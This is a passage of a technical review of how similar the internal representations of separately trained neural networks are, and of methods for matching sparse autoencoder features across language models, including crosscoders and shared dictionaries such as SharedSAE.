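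The theorem also does not guarantee that the function is simple. It might be highly nonlinear, and the agents would still have to find it. A network's activation vector is also not automatically a latent variable in a probabilistic model. Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect networks to represent natural latents anyway. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel benefits from the smallest variable that mediates, and a system that must tolerate the loss of individual inputs benefits from variables that many inputs reveal. If a natural latent exists, it is that variable in both cases, but many sets of observations have no natural latent.

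### Two measures of similarity

Two measures dominate the empirical debate. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), in its common linear form, compares the similarities between inputs in one network with those in the other. After subtracting each network's average representation, let Aᵢⱼ be the product aᵢ·aⱼ of the first network's representations of inputs i and j, and let Bᵢⱼ be the same for the second. Then

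CKA = Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σ Aᵢⱼ² × Σ Bᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two tables of products, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Nearest-neighbour overlap instead finds the k closest inputs to each input in both networks and takes the average fraction that the two sets share:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Neighbour overlap and CKA can disagree sharply, so high overlap is a weak reason to expect a good linear map. Suppose one network places six inputs on a line at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and another places the same inputs at 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is perfect. But the CKA is only 0.25, and the best affine map between the two networks explains only a quarter of the variance. A specification that labels each state by its nearest labelled example would still work in the second network, but one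 that flags values above 15 would flag the wrong pair of inputs.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its critics

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis of 2024 holds that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their architectures, training data and objectives differ. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Huh and colleagues compare training data to the shadows and suggest that models recover "ever better representations of the actual world outside the cave" (quoted in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, 2026). Their main evidence was that better-performing language models shared more neighbours with vision models when the language models read captions and the vision models saw the matching photographs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes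 that researchers still disagree about what object the representations are converging to.

In February 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* repeated the comparison on 1,024 photographs with captions and 204 pairs of models. Width and depth inflate the scores in different ways:

- Width: even unrelated representations have a positive CKA, which grows with the ratio of width to the number of inputs. This ratio was as high as 8. The neighbour overlap expected by chance, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width and was only about 0.01.
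- Depth: Huh and colleagues reported the highest score among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs from which a high score can arise by chance.

The correction is to shuffle one model's inputs many times, recompute the highest score each time, and use the 95th percentile of these scores, τ, as the new zero point. A score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the ranking of the language models by performance from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper calls this purely local convergence the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

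In their October reply, Shi and colleagues explain how the correction itself could have removed the global trend. The CKA expected by chance differs between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses. Correcting the maximum over all layers subtracts roughly the highest chance level of any layer, which can grow faster with model size than the score does. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 and a large one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45, the corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the order reverses. Among the LLaMA-1 models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the corrected trend with model size kept its sign. Neighbour overlap avoids the problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

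The evidence for local agreement also depends on how many inputs and neighbours are compared. Shi and colleagues discuss another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, which found that neighbour overlap collapsed on much larger sets of inputs unless k, the number of neighbours compared, grew in proportion. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to scale, since a photograph's ten nearest neighbours among a million are much closer to it than its ten nearest among a thousand. Two networks may both place a photograph of a dog near other dogs but differ in which dogs they place closest to it.

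*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* reports larger-scale agreement between models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that, of the links two models' trees shared, about 88 per cent joined an input to its nearest neighbour.

### Untrained networks

Shuffling the inputs shows how similar two networks would appear if their responses were unrelated, but not how much of their similarity comes from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models from eight families, using their representations of the last token of 800 reasoning problems. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while versions with random weights averaged 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained versions, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained models.

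Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer architecture, and that training makes models less similar. At the least, a raw CKA of 0.6 or even 0.8 is not evidence that two models have learned the same things. Researchers need to compare it with the score for untrained versions of the same models on the same inputs.

The result does not show that trained models share less useful information. CKA gives the most weight to the largest differences between inputs, and the 800 problems came from four benchmarks with different formats, which even random layers might separate. Training could replace these crude distinctions with finer ones that matter more but agree less closely between models. Stitching can distinguish shared useful information from shared crude distinctions, at least in image classifiers, where Bansal and colleagues found a high penalty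 when the source network was untrained and the cut was deep.

Usama and Chang also divided each trained model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. This does not necessarily contradict the GPT-2 result, in which the last layers were the most alike, because that result used canonical correlation. Canonical correlation ignores any invertible linear change, including stretching, while CKA ignores only rotation and uniform scaling. Models from different families also have different vocabularies and give different answers, so the conditions of the theorem do not hold for them. A good linear map could therefore still exist between late layers with low CKA, but low CKA is not a reason to expect one.

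### Shared data, scale and what a representation is about

Some critics accept that representations have become more similar but reject the claim that this reveals the structure of reality. Large models learn from overlapping collections of text and photographs, which people made with human instruments for human purposes. Models could converge on the regularities of this material without capturing anything beyond it. Larger models also offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue that the evidence supports only the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. Similarity also does not reliably track accuracy. Usama and Chang found higher CKA similarity on problems that most models got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite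 pattern.

The best answer is that a map between two networks does not need the stronger claim. If both networks learned from the same kind of data and will operate on the same kind of input, it matters little whether the structure they share comes from the world or only from the data. The theorems above likewise require the networks' predictions to agree, not to be true. Chance similarity from scale also cannot easily explain why some fitted maps transfer steering vectors on words held out from the fit, or why translators trained without paired examples can match unseen texts. But this answer gives no reason to expect a map to work if the new network learned from a different kind of data, or if the goal refers to something the shared data describes badly.

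Even a perfect map would leave a further difficulty. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active when a network sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". Its correlation with the inputs doesn't determine which interpretation is right. If a second network has a matching state that also responds to badly lit horses, the two states will align perfectly, but their alignment won't determine it either. A specification that rewards the presence of dogs would then transfer to the second network with the same error.

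Landau and Keren suggest that the content of a state depends partly on its function, meaning how later parts of the system use it and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. On this view, to know whether two networks share the concept "dog", a researcher must examine how each network uses the state as well as which inputs activate it.

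## Matching sparse features of separately trained language models

A specification that depends on a single concept, such as whether an animal is injured, doesn't need a map of the whole representation. If the old network's sparse autoencoder has a feature for injury, one can look for the corresponding feature in a sparse autoencoder trained on the new network and use that feature in the specification instead. Matching features is difficult because two sparse autoencoders often divide up representations differently, even when they are trained on the same network.

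### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns a representation h into a list of feature activations z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the representation from that list. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describe the general form, which in simplified notation is

z = σ(Eh + b)
ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are fixed vectors, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction of one feature and has length one, so the activation zᵢ is how much of direction i goes into the reconstruction. The features usually far outnumber the entries in h, but only a few are active at a time. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiments, the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which at most 64 are active on any token.

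The function σ helps to keep most activations at zero. In the simplest design, σ is ReLU and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises large activations. A TopK autoencoder needs no such penalty, because it sets all but the k largest activations to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero. Without some rule of this kind, countless combinations of features would reconstruct h equally well. Many features learned under such a rule respond to something a person can describe, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency.

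The order of the features is arbitrary, like the order of a network's neurons, so feature 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 12 in another.

### Pairing features by their activations

The usual way to find counterparts is to compare when the features are active:

1. Run both models on the same text.
2. Align the tokens, so that each position in one model's record refers to the same piece of text as in the other's.
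3. Use each model's autoencoder to compute the activation of every feature on every token.
4. For each feature i of the old model and j of the new one, compute the correlation ρᵢⱼ = cov(zᵢ, z′ⱼ) / (sᵢs′ⱼ), where s is the standard deviation of a feature's activations.
5. Pair the features by best match or by one-to-one assignment.

Best match pairs each old feature with the new feature it correlates with most, even if another old feature has the same partner. One-to-one assignment uses each feature only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing efficiently. The table shows a made-up example where the two methods produce different pairings.

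| Old feature | New feature 1 | New feature 2 | New feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Puppies | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Injuries | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Best match pairs both "dogs" and "puppies" with new feature 1. One-to-one assignment pairs "puppies" with new feature 1 and "dogs" with new feature 2, for a total of 0.75 + 0.85 + 0.60 = 2.20. If "dogs" kept its best match, "puppies" would have to take new feature 2, and the total would be 1.70. Best match works better for a specification that refers only to dogs. But if a specification gives dogs and puppies different values, best match loses the distinction because it reads the same new feature for both.

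Researchers used both procedures on single neurons long before they applied them to sparse features. In 2015, *Convergent Learning* compared four image classifiers trained from different starting weights. Most first-layer neurons had the same partner under both procedures, but where the partners differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. One possible reason is that one network might use six neurons for faces and another five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Some neurons had no close counterpart under either procedure, with best-match correlations as low as about 0.3.

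Rare features can correlate perfectly by chance. If two features are each active on only one token, and it is the same token, their correlation is 1. *SharedSAE* (2026) therefore counts only features that are active at least 10 times. It uses best match between separate dictionaries as a control for a single dictionary trained jointly on several models, because no one-to-one pairing could give higher correlations.

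A quicker alternative, which requires no text, is to compare the features' decoder directions by cosine similarity. This makes sense only if the directions lie in a common space, as they do for two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model. Separately trained models have different coordinates and often different widths, so comparing their features this way first requires a map between the two spaces.

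### The first large test across models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the first large test on different language models. An earlier comparison had covered two toy models with one layer each. Lan and colleagues paired features by best match on 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text for most models, then filtered the pairs in three ways:

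- They removed pairs with features that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or markers such as the end of a text.
- They kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among the five tokens that activated each feature most.
- They removed pairs in which several features had the same partner.

About 10 to 30 per cent of the pairs usually remained. Lan and colleagues then tested whether the paired features were arranged similarly in the two models. They compared the decoder directions using SVCCA, which discards low-variance directions and then applies canonical correlation analysis. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A second measure, which compares the distances between features within each model, gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. The paired directions therefore agree much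 more closely up to a linear map than in their distances.

Groups of features with related meanings also matched. Between Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Country features scored 0.72 between the same models but 0.39 between two Gemma models, where the difference from shuffled pairs was not statistically significant.

These scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters, and the keyword filter selects pairs with similar meanings. They show that two models can share a substantial, similarly arranged set of features, but not how likely a particular feature is to have a counterpart. They also don't show whether the discarded pairs reflect differences between the models or between the dictionaries.

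### Changing only the random seed

To see how much dictionaries differ even when the language model is the same, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then matched the features of each pair one-to-one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

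Only 42 per cent of features were shared in Pythia-160M, with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, and 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the representations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

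How often features recur depends on the autoencoder's design. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared the results with those from other designs. They called a feature stable if it had a counterpart in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it had one in at most 5 per cent, again with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

| Design | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
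|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design also reconstructed the representations worst. Longer training did not eliminate the instability, since the unstable share of the TopK features levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different descriptions of the same part of the representation space. Suppose a model stores some concept as a position in a plane. One dictionary might cover the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest directions from the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the features match even though both dictionaries cover the same plane.

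Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, but those inside it reappeared in only about a quarter. In GPT-2, the space spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. They do not claim that this explains every unstable feature.

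### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in the same direction but be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when each is removed. Li used the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, paired features by decoder direction across seeds, and subtracted each feature's contribution from the model's representations. If δ is the resulting change in the model's output and δ′ is the change from removing the partner, the error is

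ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. The pass rate was 12 per cent at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large. When Li shuffled the partners, no pair passed.

Li also derived the same error at the layer where the features are removed, before the rest of the model has processed the change:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

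Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and r is the ratio of the lists' lengths. If the directions are identical and the activations are equally strong (c = r = 1) but ρ = 0.8, the error is 0.4, which exceeds the limit of 0.25. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, no matter how well the activations agree. The threshold of 0.7 that many studies use is therefore too loose for deciding whether one feature can replace another in an intervention. Applying the 0.25 limit to this simpler error correctly predicted the outcome of the full test for about 99 per cent of pairs.

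A specification that only reads a feature needs the activations to agree (a high ρ) but doesn't depend on the decoder directions. It can correct for a constant difference in strength.

If unstable features are different descriptions of a shared space, a combination of several features might be able to replace a missing one. Li tried this with weighted sums of the contributions of all features in the other dictionary. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or less for the encoder or decoder directions, and at most 11 of these passed. Covering the same space is evidently not enough, probably because the combination must also become active on the same inputs. But Li's autoencoders were trained on only 4,000 images, and nobody has shown the same result in language models.

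### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a fixed set of features could exist even though dictionaries vary. They assume that a model's representation of any input x is f(x) = Az(x), where A contains the directions of the "atomic" features and at most K entries of z(x) are non-zero. If the inputs combine these features in enough different ways, the description is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the representations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs.

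Real dictionaries are probably too small to hold every atomic feature. Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary of size m still recovers atomic feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (the sum of pⱼ over all features j that rank below the m most common)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which feature i is active and C is a constant. Two dictionaries should therefore agree on the most common features and differ on the rare ones. The proof requires inputs on which each feature is active without the other, since no dictionary could separate two features that always occur together.

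Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of 4,096 had counterparts in every larger dictionary. They also trained dictionaries for the same embedding model on five different collections of text. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the dictionary directions matched at a cosine similarity of 0.7. At most 15 per cent of principal components matched, and usually none did.

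The principal components are a weak baseline because, when the representations vary about equally in several directions, a small change in the data can rotate the components freely among them. The range of 26 to 59 per cent includes Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, so the two studies differ more in interpretation than in results. Paulo and Belrose emphasise that a larger dictionary shares a smaller fraction of its features, whereas Peng and colleagues emphasise that many features persist as dictionaries grow.

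Peng and colleagues found both trends when they matched features of the Gemini model with features of the Nemotron model, using one-to-one assignment on the activations for 89 million texts. The number of matches rose with dictionary size, while the fraction of features that matched generally fell. With 131,072 features in each dictionary, about 11,000 pairs (8 per cent) had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21 per cent) had one of at least 0.5. The shared features included mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and trigonometric half-angle identities. Two models can therefore both have features for thousands of quite specific concepts, but a randomly chosen feature from one dictionary would probably have no close counterpart in the other.

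### Matching distributions of representations

Correlation has a blind spot. If one feature is active on the word "dog" and another on the word "puppy", they are never active on the same token, so their correlation is about zero despite their related meanings. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the representations on which features are active instead:

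1. Find the K tokens on which a feature is most active, and divide each activation by their sum. The results are weights that add up to 1.
2. Represent each of these tokens by its vector in a common reference space.
3. Do the same for a second feature.
4. Calculate the lowest cost of moving the first feature's weights onto the second's, where the cost of moving weight between two tokens grows with the distance between their vectors.

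This lowest cost is a Wasserstein distance, and finding it is an optimal transport problem. If πₚ_q is the weight moved from token p to token q and Cₚ_q is the cost per unit of weight, the distance is the minimum of Σ πₚ_qCₚ_q.

Cao and colleagues used the method to match features across layers of a single model. They used one of the two layers as the reference space and looked up its representation of each token on which the other layer's feature was active. The same step should work between two models that split text into the same tokens, but Cao and colleagues did not test this.

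Cao and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the matched features had similar meanings. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2-2B, it accepted 58.6 per cent of the matches, compared with at most 27.2 per cent for the other methods. Between layers 12 and 25, it accepted 33.6 per cent, compared with at most 13.0 per cent. In GPT-2, the advantage over comparing decoder directions was much smaller. For neighbouring layers, the language model accepted 68.2 per cent of the matches, compared with 66.2 per cent when features were matched by decoder direction. When Cao and colleagues replaced features with their matches in Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the model's prediction loss was about 2.748 for every method, so the closer meanings made little difference to how well the replacements worked.

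The method tolerates inexact matches, such as placing "dog" close to "puppy". This helps it find related features, but can make it unsuitable for specifying a goal that depends on the difference between them.

### Why counterparts go missing

Dictionary size affects which concepts get their own feature. Peng and colleagues give the example of a model with atomic features for pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with room for only one feature will learn a general pet feature. With room for two, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature will be active for all pets. This is called feature splitting. With room for three, it can learn pets, dogs and cats separately.

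Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in a real dictionary, for a feature that responds to words beginning with "a". With 512 features, it was active on 96 per cent of words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, the share fell to 24 per cent because a separate "ab" feature was active instead, but with 131,072 it rose again to 95 per cent. The loss at intermediate sizes disappeared when they allowed more features to be active at once. Two models' dictionaries may therefore fail to match just because they differ in size or sparsity.

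In a related problem called absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words beginning with "L" that may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary also has a feature for "lion". For a specification, such gaps could matter more than the lower correlation they cause. For example, a feature for injuries might correlate well with its counterpart overall but miss burns because the new dictionary has a separate feature for them.

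Some concepts may not fit into single directions. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points on a circle. The autoencoders kept reducing their loss by dividing the circle among dozens of features, each covering a short arc. Two autoencoders could divide the same circle at different places. In a simulation of an extreme case, an autoencoder with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, because a single common concept used most of the remaining features. Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether this happens in real models. When they varied the points' distances from the centre, which may be more realistic, the loss stopped improving after a few features.

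The number of matches also depends on the threshold. Lowering the required correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 more than doubled the matches between the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries. A reported match rate therefore means little without the threshold and the measure used.

Activations are hard to align between models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If one tokenizer keeps "unhappiness" as a single token and another splits it into three, there is no obvious position at which to compare the models' activations. Lan and colleagues therefore studied only models with the same tokenizer. When they tried pairing features by meaning alone, the results were inconsistent. Peng and colleagues avoided the problem because an embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, but that discards information about where in the text a feature is active.

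### What an unmatched feature shows

A feature can go unmatched even if the other model represents the same concept. That model's dictionary may have missed the concept's direction or divided the concept among several features. Paulo and Belrose's results make these explanations plausible, since most features went unmatched between dictionaries they trained on the same model.

One way to check for a real difference between the models is to train several autoencoders on each. A difference is more likely if a feature recurs in nearly every dictionary of the old model but in none of the new model's. A more direct check is to train a linear probe on the new model's representations to predict when the old feature is active. If the probe succeeds on new text, the information is present and linearly readable, and the specification can use the probe instead of a matched feature. If the probe fails,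 the information may still be present in a nonlinear form.

Dismissing unmatched features as unimportant is also risky, because a feature that rarely affects the next word could still be the one a goal depends on. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features affected GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features. But unstable features were also active less often, on an average of 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones.

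A feature's description cannot replace these checks. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the autoencoder's features still had descriptions that predicted their activations well. Very few of those features recurred when the seed changed.

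## Training one feature dictionary for several models

Matching features between separately trained dictionaries is unreliable partly because each dictionary divides up the representations in its own way. Researchers can avoid this by training one dictionary on several models, so that a feature has the same index in all of them. A specification written in terms of those features would then apply to every model the dictionary covers. However, it is hard to tell whether the models really share the features or the training only makes it look that way.

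### One activation and several directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reads and reconstructs several representations together. If h₁ and h₂ are two models' representations of the same text, the crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + b)
ĥ₁ = D₁z + c₁,  ĥ₂ = D₂z + c₂

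Each feature i has a single activation zᵢ but two directions, d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ, one for each model. Training minimises

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

If feature i helps to reconstruct only the second model's activations, the penalty shrinks its decoder vector for the first model, d₁ᵢ, toward zero. The relative decoder norm, ‖d₂ᵢ‖ / (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖), is therefore near 0.5 for a shared feature, near 0 for one exclusive to the first model, and near 1 for one exclusive to the second.

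Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. The features' relative norms fell into three clear groups, one of shared features and one of features exclusive to each model. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand features, most with no obvious interpretation. Almost all the shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but for a few thousand the directions were nearly unrelated or opposed, perhaps because the fine-tuned model used an old concept in a new way.

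Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, argue that features exclusive to one model are hard to interpret because they compete with shared features for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces two reconstruction errors, so its net benefit is twice that of an exclusive feature. An exclusive feature therefore has to represent more to be included. In their models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Forcing a small group of features to be shared, and giving that group a lower penalty, made the exclusive features easier to interpret.

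### False differences

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a weak but real contribution to zero. Suppose a feature with an activation of 1 contributes a vector of length s to a model. Training gives the crosscoder's vector the length n that minimises (s − n)² + λn, which is s − λ/2, or zero if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model becomes 2.5, and a contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes 0. The feature then appears exclusive to the chat model when judged by relative norm, although both models have it.

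In latent decoupling, the crosscoder gives each model its own feature for a concept that both models share. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because the total zᵢ‖d₁ᵢ‖ + zᵢ‖d₂ᵢ‖ is the same whether the two directions belong to one feature or to two.

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues found the factor β by which to scale each supposedly chat-only feature's contribution to best fit the base model's representations. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. A crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most failed a test based on these ratios.

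The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs. BatchTopK doesn't push short directions to zero, and representing one concept with two features uses two of the kept activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed the test.

Minder and colleagues also added these features' contributions to the base model's representations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Early in a response, the half of the features with the most one-sided norms closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed 6 per cent. But over full responses, adding the part of the chat model's representation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding all of the crosscoder's features together. A specification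 written in terms of the dictionary's features could not refer to anything in that unreconstructed part.

### Models with different architectures

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) were the first to use crosscoders to find differences between models with different architectures. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. In Qwen3-8B's part they found a feature that controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's part they found one for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature behind GPT-OSS-20B's refusals on copyright grounds.

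The size of each reserved part is chosen before training, so finding a feature there is weak evidence that it is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore fitted a separate linear map between the models, used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. The features above received the highest possible score for exclusivity. But most features in the reserved parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the narrower political features appeared in only some training runs.

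Even a high score reflects only how a model represents a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Llama may well represent alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, but without a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's.

Researchers can use the shared features to translate a steering vector from one model to another. To move a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to the vector, then averaged the same features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way.

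### Choosing features by vote

A crosscoder computes its activations from all the models together, which is a drawback when a new network is meant to replace the old one. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a method called USAE, applied to three vision models. At each training step, one randomly chosen model encodes the input, and every model's decoder is trained to reconstruct that model's own representation from the result. *SPARC* (2025) instead adds up all the models' activations and keeps the same k features for every model. With this joint selection, reconstruction of one model from another kept improving as k grew, whereas it improved at first and then got worse when features were selected separately for each model.

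*SharedSAE*, from September 2026, combines joint choice with practice at choosing alone. Each training step works as follows:

1. Split the text with every model's tokenizer. Starting from the same place, keep extending whichever window covers the least text until all the windows contain the same text. If one model has "1989" as a single token and another has "198" and "9", the windows close after one and two tokens.
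2. Take each model's representation at the last token of its window, and use that model's own encoder to compute its activations aₘ over the shared dictionary.
3. Divide each model's activations by their length, add them up, and select the k features with the largest totals: TopK(Σ aₘ/‖aₘ‖).
4. On a random half of the steps, let one model make the selection alone.
5. Reconstruct every model from its own selected activations and, after rescaling, from each other model's.

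Without the division in step 3, the model with the largest activations dominates the vote. In one test with four models, Gemma accounted for 93 per cent of it. Step 4 prepares each model to be used without the others. Without that step, Gemma's activations explained only 16 per cent of the variance when the choice depended on Gemma alone, compared with 73 per cent when the step was included.

### Results on four language models

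The researchers trained SharedSAE on versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 with between one and two billion parameters. The dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 128 could be active at a time. They also trained a separate dictionary for each model and three alternative shared dictionaries. For the results below, the active features were selected using only one model's representation. "Predictions preserved" is 1 if replacing the model's representation with the reconstruction does not raise the model's prediction loss, and 0 if the reconstruction is no better than the average representation.

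| Dictionary | Variance explained | Predictions preserved | Median correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.428 after matching |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 | 0.785 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.770 | 0.000 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 | |

SharedSAE explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as the separate dictionaries. Its features correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the best matches between those dictionaries. Even when two separate dictionaries were trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds, their matched features had a correlation of only 0.77.

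The median correlations of zero for USAE and SPARC overstate how badly they failed. When each of SPARC's four models selected features independently, they still agreed on 49 of 128 for a typical token, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma used about 7,700 of SPARC's features and OLMo about 31,000, so the median mostly reflects rarely active features on which the other models disagree. Among the features Gemma used, correlations were between 0.74 and 0.77. The comparison also relies on the SharedSAE researchers' own versions of USAE and the crosscoder. The correlations for USAE and SPARC come from shorter training runs than those in the other two columns.

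The test most relevant to carrying a goal between networks used one model's encoder and another's decoder. The source model alone determined the features, and the scale was fixed in advance, so the translation used no information from the receiver's representation. Its average score for preserving the receiver's predictions was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the receiver's own encoder, but the divergence from the receiver's normal output probabilities roughly doubled.

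### Attaching a new model to a frozen dictionary

To add a new model, *SharedSAE* freezes the original models' encoders and decoders and trains only an encoder and a decoder for the new one. Retraining the dictionary for every new model could change its features each time, making it poorly suited to a lasting specification. The original models select the features on half of the training steps, and the new model selects them on the other half.

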